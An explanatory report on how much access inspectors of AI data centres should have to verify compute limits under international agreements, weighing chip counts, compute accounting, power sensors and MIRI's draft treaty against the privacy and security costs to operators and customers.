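# How much access data centre inspectors should have: verifying compute use against the costs to privacy and security

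## What data centre inspectors would check, and what else they could see

An AI data centre inspection is a check by an outside party on which chips a data centre holds and what work they do. Most proposals for inspections come from researchers who study agreements that would cap the size of AI training runs or require states to declare large runs in advance. A state gains little from a cap if it cannot tell whether its rival is complying. No such agreement is in force, so the proposals borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. But unlike a missile silo, which holds one state's secrets, a data centre may hold a developer's unreleased model, the private data of thousands of unrelated customers, and sometimes military work, all at once.

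### Chips, training and inference

An AI data centre consists of racks of specialised processors, the fast cables that connect them, and power and cooling equipment. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips built for AI. Researchers often count them in "H100-equivalents", after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously and occupy a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

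The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model by processing enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that the finished model consists of. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both, and a visitor cannot tell which they are doing by looking at a rack.

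The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave about 10²⁵ FLOP for the most powerful systems of that year, and the largest runs have grown since. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them at 40% of full speed would take about a month to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten found four treaty proposals that would forbid training above a specific size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

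Data and algorithms matter as much to the result as compute, the computing power itself, but they are information that anyone can copy onto a drive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that states can more easily place checkable controls on compute because it is a physical asset. Compute also comes from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced production. In principle, someone could count the chips as they leave the factory.

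Compute is only a proxy for the risks people worry about. Inspectors could prove that a run stayed under a compute limit without anyone knowing whether that limit is low enough to keep the world safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this gap and leaves it for others to address. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit that works today may need to be lowered later.

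### Three questions for an inspector

- Are the declared chips there?
- What work did they do?
- Does the inspected party have other chips that it has not declared?

Inspectors can check which chips are present by walking through the building with a list of serial numbers. Checking what the chips did is harder, because it also covers every hour between visits. Inspectors would need some form of compute accounting, which means adding up the chips' work until too little time remains unexplained for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which exempts smaller users.

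Inspecting declared sites, however thoroughly, cannot rule out chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before any other part of an agreement as limits tighten. Epoch AI, working from public sources, had located sites that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, though, and it could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

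A hidden site matters more when the limit is lower. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about one month to reach 10²⁴.

### The ladder of access

In an early attempt to lay out the options, Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods in three groups, according to whose consent each needs. A state can use five of them on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, need the consent of the inspected state. The remaining two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips, need rules that bind the chip makers.

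The table below uses a different order, from the least intrusive access to the most, because this is more useful for deciding how much inspectors should see. Its last column lists collateral information, meaning anything an inspector learns other than whether the inspected party kept the rule.

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Collateral information |
|---|---|---|---|
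| Satellite images and power records | That a large site exists, and its rough size | What the chips do; where small sites are | Location, pace of construction, approximate capacity |
| Reports by the operator | What the operator claims about chips, energy and use | Whether the claims are true | Expansion plans, efficiency, perhaps the split between research and sales |
| A visit to count chips and read serial numbers | That the declared chips were in place that day | What they did before and after | Floor plan, suppliers, network and cooling design, guards |
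| Seals and cameras | That nobody moved or opened the hardware between visits | What software ran on it | Staff routines, repairs, timing of upgrades |
| Permanent inspectors | Tampering, soon after it happens | What software ran, without further data | All of the above, continuously, plus contact with staff |
| Usage logs and network data | Which jobs ran, on how many chips, for how long | Whether false entries hide a job, without an independent check | Customers' identities, research direction, size and timing of new models |
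| Code, training data and weights | What a declared run produced, and how the model does on tests | How the model will behave in every situation | Nearly everything of value; whoever copies the weights has the model |

Large data centres are easier to detect from outside than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a classifier for satellite images, by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single analysis with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but there is a plausible physical reason for the result. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look unusual on such a small building, while a site with 1,000 can use the air-cooled units found on any hospital. Power records are also ambiguous, since a steady load of 10 megawatts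 might come from a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

In the European Union, operators above a certain power demand must already disclose their energy performance, according to TechTarget's *Regulation watch*. Typical figures are water use and the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches the computers, neither of which shows what the chips compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company also keep a database of its workloads, with the chip-hours, user, model and data for each, and publish only totals. In their example, work on new capabilities takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. The totals would show outsiders the company's priorities, while an auditor who checked them against the database would also see user identifiers and the names of training files, which puts the auditor several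 rows further down the table. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and they propose further auditing.

The 2026 feasibility study *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors match chip identifiers against the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. Such measures have precedents. The New START treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts uniquely numbered seals on nuclear material, and START I allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher and colleagues (2025) expect that reasonable assurance would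 require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors.

However, even inspectors who lived at the site might not know what ran there. Wasil and colleagues concede that inspections could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept activity logs. The move from guarding hardware to reading logs is therefore the important increase in access, because it is when inspectors begin to learn what the chips did and also begin to see information about customers and research plans.

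Sensors might make that step less intrusive. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew while idling, training and answering requests. A detector fitted only to the permitted work, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. The current shows what kind of work the GPU is doing, but reveals far less about its content than a log would. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record the "permitted" sample, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a problem, so somebody has to supervise the recording. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour,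 unless the system pooled the signals.

Another approach monitors the data centre's link to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes time-stamping all traffic in and out and storing only a short fingerprint of it. The operator must later be able to show that its declared workloads match the fingerprint. Other proposals use network taps, which record or fingerprint the data passing between chips, or confidential computing, which uses chip features that keep data hidden during processing and can prove which code ran.

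Even access to a model's weights would not let inspectors verify everything. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used neutron signatures to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI allows no equivalent measurement, because weights and code give no outward sign of whether a model will, for example, refuse an unlawful launch order. This limitation affects some rules much more than others. Checking a cap on the number of chips requires a count, and checking a cap on FLOP requires logs or an equivalent. Only rules about what a model can do or how it behaves require access to the model, and inspectors may remain unsure about compliance with those rules even with full access.

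### Who is inspecting whom

Much of the argument about access goes wrong because people have different inspectors in mind.

A government that inspects firms on its own territory can legally demand documents, punish firms for false ones and search for hidden sites. The firms may worry about leaks and trade secrets, but the inspector is not a foreign power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list this kind of domestic oversight separately from verification. Under "transparency" they want the US government and public to see more of how companies automate AI research, and under "verification" they want technology for parties that distrust each other.

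A state that exports chips has no right to enter the foreign data centres that use them, though it can refuse to sell more. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on foreign data centres that rent out advanced American chips, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. That is far below the size at which satellites are reliable, so the rule has to rely on paperwork. The bureau expects exporters to keep records of how the data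 centre checks its customers, and it treats a data centre's failure to supply enough information as a warning sign. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, which let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

Rivals under a treaty cannot compel each other, and each suspects the other's inspectors of spying. The trade-off between transparency and security is sharpest here, because access that proves compliance can also reveal what a rival could exploit. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* takes as its test case an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let each other monitor it. Actual diplomacy is far from such an agreement. Before the November 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent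 spoke of exchanging methods for testing models and of a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

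European regulators can require data centres to report their energy use, but that is no evidence that the Chinese government would hand over logs. Fear of foreign spies is also a weak reason to keep a domestic regulator out.

### Go deep, limit the view, or stay outside

One of three recurring positions in the debate is that inspectors should have physical access to the chips and see evidence of every large workload. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, describe a regime in which every chip is in a monitored facility and the power is shut off wherever doubt remains.

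Others accept checks inside the building but want rules or devices that pass on little more than a verdict. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to work on evidence about AI systems that does not require unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data centre computing verifiable in this way. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that until then a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

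The last group would not send inspectors into data centres, either because they think they can learn enough from satellites, supply chains and informants or because they think no inspection is worth the information it would expose.

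## The case for deeper access

The main argument for sending inspectors deep into data centres is that states might want an agreement before less intrusive methods are available. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. They concluded that the vast majority of methods need years of research before they can be used, but that more physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. For example, inspectors who can read the code on a chip do not need technology for proving to outsiders which code it ran.

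Scher and Thiergart consider a state that owns the chips, can take them apart, and will spend billions of dollars to hide a forbidden training run. They would like verification to make such a run take more than 100 times as long. Many technical checks fall far short of this. If disguising the run makes training only 20% slower, the state can pay for the extra time.

Their estimates of how long each method would take to prepare show why they put so much weight on access:

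| Method | Access it needs | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Reports by operators | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Entry to the building | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with a supervised sample | Entry, plus temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Entry and cameras, but no code | Under 2 years |
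| Locating chips by the delay of their signals | None, if the chips are secure | 2 to 4 years |
| Rerunning declared work | Code and data, in a data centre both sides trust | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors attached to the chips | Temporary access to install them | 2 to 5 years |

These are rough estimates from 2024. A year later, Scher and three MIRI colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips, and still expected these mechanisms to take another two to five years.

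Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about devices, but they too expect states to be able to circumvent them until the research advances considerably. In the meantime, they point to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, which need little preparation and could expose cheating without showing inspectors any code. Nobody knows how reliable these methods would be, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

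### Counting chips and watching the doors

In the low-technology scheme, each country first declares which of its data centres hold AI chips, counts the chips and keeps a register of where they are. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. The sample can be fairly small. If an operator had secretly removed 100 chips from a site of 10,000, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

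Chips could still leave the building between visits, so Scher and Thiergart propose adding cameras pointed at the hardware and joint checks on everything that passes through the gates. Data centres already have fences and cameras, but under this proposal foreign inspectors could watch the footage or, more likely, install their own cameras.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. In 2024, fewer than 20 facilities fabricated the most advanced AI chips, so tracking chips from the start is much easier than searching for them later. Older chips are harder to track because millions were already in use and nobody had kept a central record of them.

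A chip could in principle report its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer would show roughly how far the chip is from that server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key. If a state extracted that key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state. Inspectors who can see the chip do not have to rely on its key.

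### Telling training from other work

Sensors can help inspectors distinguish training from inference, because the two tend to use power and networks differently. But a state that controls the software can make training look like permitted inference. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. A state could slow its training to 20%, and it might well accept that the run would take twice as long.

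Another difficulty with the sensors is that a country has to test them on its own chips and models, while its rival may use different chips, different software and models the country has never seen. A reading may therefore look suspicious only because it is unfamiliar.

Temporary access to code would address both problems. The operator runs one of its usual permitted jobs, such as answering questions with a particular model, while an inspector reads the code and confirms that the chips are running that job. Instruments record the power draw and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector checks only that the readings stay close to the recorded pattern. A state that wants to train in secret then has to make the training match this narrow pattern, recorded on its own machines. If the readings drift, or the operator introduces a new kind of work, the inspector asks to see the code again.

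The sample job can use harmless inputs. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same readings whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so the inspector would not need to see the sensitive questions. The inspector would still see valuable code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live at the site with limited contact with home until what they had learned was out of date, which could take from a few months to a couple of years.

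When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the published experiments on recognising workloads had not involved anyone trying to fool the detector. Kimpson's experiments with disguised training have since partly addressed this. They needed a supervised recording, which supports the case for letting someone read the code while the recording is made. Scher and Thiergart admit that even with this access, inspectors might struggle to be sure that the code they read is the code running on the chips.

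Another proposed method requires entry to the building but no access to code. When many groups of chips train one model together, they usually have to exchange gradients, which are used to correct the model's weights. When a group runs inference, answering users' questions, only text has to pass in and out. Inspectors could therefore let about 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give each group only a very slow link to the outside, which would hinder training across groups while still allowing inference. For a large model released by Meta, the ordinary form of shared training needed roughly 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference.

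Better training methods would narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart guess that existing ideas could together cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000, which would still leave a factor of about 150. But their illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes a second would considerably hinder permitted work. Loading the model onto the chips would take about 75 days, so the equipment would occasionally have to open a faster connection, and some sites might have to stop generating images and video. The limit would also do little against training that spends most of its computation generating examples for the model to learn from, since generating them is itself inference. Reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones, already works partly this way.

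### Compute accounting

A cap on FLOP applies to a total, so inspectors need a way to turn scattered evidence about individual jobs into a conclusion about a whole site. Compute accounting works as follows:

1. Inspectors count the chips and calculate how many operations the site could have performed over a period such as 90 days.
2. The operator hands over a register of its jobs, with the chips, the hours and the number of operations for each.
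3. Inspectors check the entries. They might read code, compare sensor readings with a supervised sample, or rerun part of the declared work.
4. They subtract the work they have confirmed from the site's capacity. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the site passes.

A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and working at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 32% of the chips' time over that period, so inspectors must account for more than two thirds of the chips' time before they can rule out such a run.

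If the site has 100,000 chips, the same run needs only about 3% of their time, and inspectors must account for about 97%. Lowering the limit has the same effect as enlarging the site:

| Chips at the site | Share of 90 days needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Share needed for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 0.32% |

These shares rest on assumptions that favour the inspectors. The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty assume in their own calculation that chips run at 50% of full speed and use a less precise number format, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100. On those assumptions, the forbidden run would take only 13% of the 10,000 chips' time. Inspectors should probably assume that a cheat will use its chips efficiently.

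An operator could also spread the run over several inspection periods. If it diverted 10% of the 10,000 chips' time, it would pass every 90-day check, because each check tolerates up to 32%, and it would finish the run during the fourth period. Inspectors therefore have to carry unexplained time forward from one period to the next.

Even if every job in the register is real, an operator still has some room to cheat. During training, chips often calculate the same thing twice because this takes less memory than storing the first result. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site claims this 50% overhead on all its work but has found a way to avoid it. A third of the chips' time is then free, which allows about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just enough for the forbidden run.

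Inspectors do not have to explain every operation, because the slow links between groups of chips would have kept those chips out of a large run, whatever else they were doing.

A count of the chips, by contrast, shows only what the site could have done. If inspectors confirm that all 10,000 chips are present and learn nothing else, they cannot rule out that the operator completed three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in the 90 days. A count alone can rule out a run of that size only at sites too small to finish one in the period, which here means fewer than about 3,200 chips, and only if those chips are not working with chips elsewhere.

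Anyone who wants to enforce a cap on FLOP at a large site needs evidence about nearly everything the chips did. This seems to me the strongest part of the case for deeper access, because it depends on arithmetic and very little on one's view of AI risk. A trusted device might do the checking, so a person may not have to read the code. But Scher and Thiergart argue that nobody has yet built a device that two rival states would both trust.

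### Why small sites matter, and hidden ones remain

A state could split a forbidden run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart compare a single site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. If splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to break a treaty could easily afford the difference. Companies currently prefer a few large sites because that saves money, so their preference is weak evidence of what a state would do to avoid detection.

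The evidence that this would work over slow connections was still limited in 2024. Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own fast network. Researchers had trained models with up to 500 steps between exchanges, instead of exchanging gradients at every step. A model with 150 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) performed about as well as one trained the ordinary way, while a model with 1.1 billion did somewhat worse. Frontier models are far larger. Still, a treaty that might last for decades can't safely assume that the technique won't improve.

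Inspectors also have to account for training runs split across sites. Twenty sites with 1,000 chips each could together complete six runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, though none could complete one alone. Inspectors who only counted the chips at each site would therefore clear all 20. If they left 16% of the time unexplained at each site, the combined time would be enough for a forbidden run, so they have to add up the unexplained time across all the sites that could work together. In a country with a million H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only about 0.3% of the national computing capacity over 90 days.

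Using thousands of small blocks of computing time would be awkward in practice, and traffic between the sites might reveal the operation. Even so, inspectors cannot safely ignore a site just because it is small.

Better algorithms also strengthen the case for deeper access. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A treaty meant to keep AI below a certain level of capability would have to cover smaller clusters every year, unless it also slowed research on algorithms.

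None of this access reveals sites that the state has not declared. Baker and colleagues treat finding those sites as a separate task, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. They think a search from outside might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not let a treaty depend on it. Access does help indirectly, because chips that inspectors have seen leave the factory and arrive at a monitored site cannot easily be moved to a secret one. It does not help with chips that disappeared before tracking began. The treaty's drafters add that these chips will remain a risk even as newer ones outnumber them, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

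### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, proposes 15 articles based on the argument for access. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a new international body would carry out the technical work. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and some of their weights were freely available. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

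These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit on further training is especially hard to enforce by accounting, because a site with 10,000 chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about seven hours, which is 0.3% of a 90-day period.

Each state would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters chose this threshold partly because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, which would make a forbidden run impractical for people with unmonitored chips. They expect that anyone can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100, including those just above their own threshold, may be quite difficult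 to find.

States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The new body could choose its own mix of checks. If it could not confirm that chips were not being used for forbidden work, the operator would have to switch them off.

For each run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show the body all the training code and data and, on request, hand over copies of the model, including the finished one. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building, and a log would record which data they looked at.

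The draft would also allow up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites in each country every year, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, so as the draft is worded, either could block one on its own territory. A refusal would presumably look suspicious, but it would not reveal what was in the building.

Another provision of the draft weakens the protection of secrets. The new body is meant to guard commercial and state secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Taken literally, this would give each government the other side's code and copies of its models. Newly approved models would be smaller than the leading models of 2025, which would limit the damage somewhat, but the same data centres would still be running the older, larger ones.

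The drafters list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept them because they think superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify drastic measures. If a single missed training run could end in extinction, the theft of trade secrets is a minor harm by comparison. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller, or that a treaty could survive an occasional violation, has far less reason to accept this level of access.

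MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same thresholds and demands for access. It also sketches a gradual route to them, in which the two countries first track their own chips, then notify each other of major training runs, and later test inspection methods together before signing a binding agreement. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the extinction risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It presents its provisions as an illustration and warns that its writers are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

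The drafters cite American practice as a precedent for intensive inspection of private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. These examples show that a business can function with inspectors permanently present, but in both cases the inspectors work for the business's own government. The drafters' closest example between rivals is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors stay permanently outside certain missile plants and scan vehicles as they left, but not enter the plants.

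### Keeping AI chips away from everything else

Proponents of deeper access argue that it need not expose too much, partly because inspectors can leave most computing alone. Ordinary processors and most gaming chips would fall outside the rules, as would smaller users of AI chips under Baker and colleagues' scheme. Scher and Thiergart think that, in the best case, inspectors might need to cover only the world's 50 largest data centres.

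They do not expect the best case to last, for the same reasons that small sites matter. The scope can spread as far as it does in the draft treaty, which sets a threshold of 16 H100s. MIRI compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A promise to inspect only large clusters is therefore credible, at least for now, if the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, but much less credible if it is 10²⁴.

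The other reply is to keep AI chips in separate buildings. If a data centre also handles hospital records or bank payments, inspectors have to sort that work from AI work, and they see more than they need to. Such a building is also much harder to switch off in a dispute. START I provides a precedent, since it banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites to make the missiles easier to monitor.

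Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could begin before any treaty exists by offering tax incentives to universities and start-ups that put their chips in shared data centres.

The draft treaty only asks states to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers. Its drafters concede that mixed sites are common and that separating them might cause more trouble than inspecting them as they are. The advice is easier to follow when building a new data centre.

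Scher and Thiergart also advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where states would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors. For existing military and intelligence computing, the draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access. This exception makes the treaty easier to sign, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would have a reason to call the site sensitive. The drafters worry that other countries would see the exception as unfair.

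Housing AI chips in separate buildings would at least keep inspectors away from computing unrelated to AI, but it would not protect a company whose confidential files pass through those chips, or the developer whose model runs on them.

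## What operators and customers stand to lose

What operators and their customers lose through an inspection depends mostly on what the inspectors can see. An inspector who can read code, or connect a device to the machines that hold the weights, might be able to take a copy of a model, which is impossible for one who only walks through the building reading serial numbers.

### What a visit alone exposes

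Model weights are the most valuable thing in a data centre. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, because whoever steals them can use the model almost without restraint. But at one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which is too much for anyone to memorise or photograph from a screen.

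Training methods are much easier to take out of a data centre. In a later report on protecting them, RAND points out that algorithmic insights exist in documents, messages and people's heads as well as in code, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker adds that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code, and that stealing it can also help a saboteur choose what to attack. An inspector who came only to count chips might therefore still learn something, especially since a good inspector would probably be an engineer. But researchers often work elsewhere, so the halls where the chips are kept may have few screens that show anything sensitive.

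A visitor would also see how the operator has arranged its network, power and cooling, and perhaps where its security is weak. Some attackers want to damage the building itself. In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The attacks caused regional outages. However, outsiders already know a good deal about large sites. The same article describes estimates of the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier data centres in the United States and China. A visit would mostly add details of the interior.

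Inspectors would also add to the number of people who could do harm from inside a data centre. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists sophisticated insiders alongside hostile states as threats to the sites that train frontier models. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders, and Level 3 is only the middle of RAND's five-level scale. Operators would have less control over inspectors than over their own staff, because an operator does not hire inspectors, cannot dismiss them and may not be able to check their backgrounds.

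IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that AI data centres are not on track to withstand the most capable states. An operator trying to improve its security has good reason not to start by letting more people in, even if inspections would add little to the risk from a state that can probably break in anyway.

Published figures for the cost of downtime are hard to find, so this estimate is rough. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a site with 10,000 of them holds about $310 million of hardware. If the chips last four years, an idle day wastes about $210,000, not counting lost sales. If inspectors checked a random sample of 300 chips and had to open the servers to read the numbers, they would need to open roughly 270 of the site's 1,250 eight-chip servers. Stopping each of those for an hour would waste very little computing time, but it would interrupt a training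 run that used the whole site. The operator could ask for the count to coincide with maintenance, but then everyone would know when the inspectors were coming. Downtime therefore seems a weak objection to an occasional count but a stronger one to frequent surprise visits.

### When inspectors read logs and code

Usage logs can reveal a developer's plans to a competitor. Code can reveal the training method, including details that a visitor to the site would see only by luck. A competitor who obtains the weights can use the model without knowing how it was trained.

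Developers may also become less willing to show the work that inspectors most need to see. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that people from AI companies and data centre firms helped to develop, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect a company close to automating its own AI research to get more of its value from internal research than from selling its model. Such a company might let inspectors read the logs of its chatbot service but refuse to show them its research cluster, where a forbidden training run would be.

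### A data centre designed to keep people out

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) makes the conflict between security and inspection unusually clear. It describes purpose-built facilities that would run finished models and protect the weights, the algorithms and the data in users' requests from theft and manipulation, even under attack by the most advanced states.

The design divides the computer system into strictly separate parts. Some of these are connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components meet their specifications. The facility would have only the features it needs, because each extra feature gives attackers another possible way in. RAND believes operators could build such facilities today with proven technologies, but recommends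 starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

This security requires giving up a lot of flexibility. The facility would have limited connections to the outside, software that does not change, and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints limit its general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Steve Comer of RAND and the security consultant William Young made similar choices for a data centre that has to resist a hostile state, in slides they presented in March (*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young 2026). Their data centre would run intermittently, tolerate delays, have no networking and keep as few people on site as possible. An ordinary cloud company could hardly sell such a service, because its customers expect to install their own software and get results immediately. Comer and Young also see limited upside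 in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make existing sites safe enough for inspectors.

The SL5 draft shows how restricted a visitor's access would be. SL5 is the top security level on RAND's scale, for sites that face hostile operations with budgets of up to a billion dollars. In areas that handle protected information, only staff with the highest clearance may walk around without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one clearance level below, needs a constant escort, and the operator logs everything they do. The draft also bans wireless devices and requires shielding to contain radio signals, as well as power equipment that prevents outsiders from analysing activity through the power line.

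Lisa Thiergart, who led this draft, also co-wrote the 2024 survey arguing that physical access can replace missing verification technology. The two positions are partly compatible, since inspectors could enter with an escort. But an escort who works for the operator can steer the visit, and inspectors looking for hidden work need to choose their own route. The protected power supply would also hide the power use by which inspectors might recognise training, so they would need a sensor inside the shielding, and the operator would have to trust it.

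Some security measures would also help inspectors. If a site runs only fixed software, inspectors can examine it once and afterwards check that nobody has changed it. In the SL5 draft, the machines that hold protected weights run only tested and signed code, and a physical limit on outgoing data would make the weights hard to steal. The limit resembles the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose to hinder forbidden training. They also suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely, so that inspectors know where every copy of the model is running.

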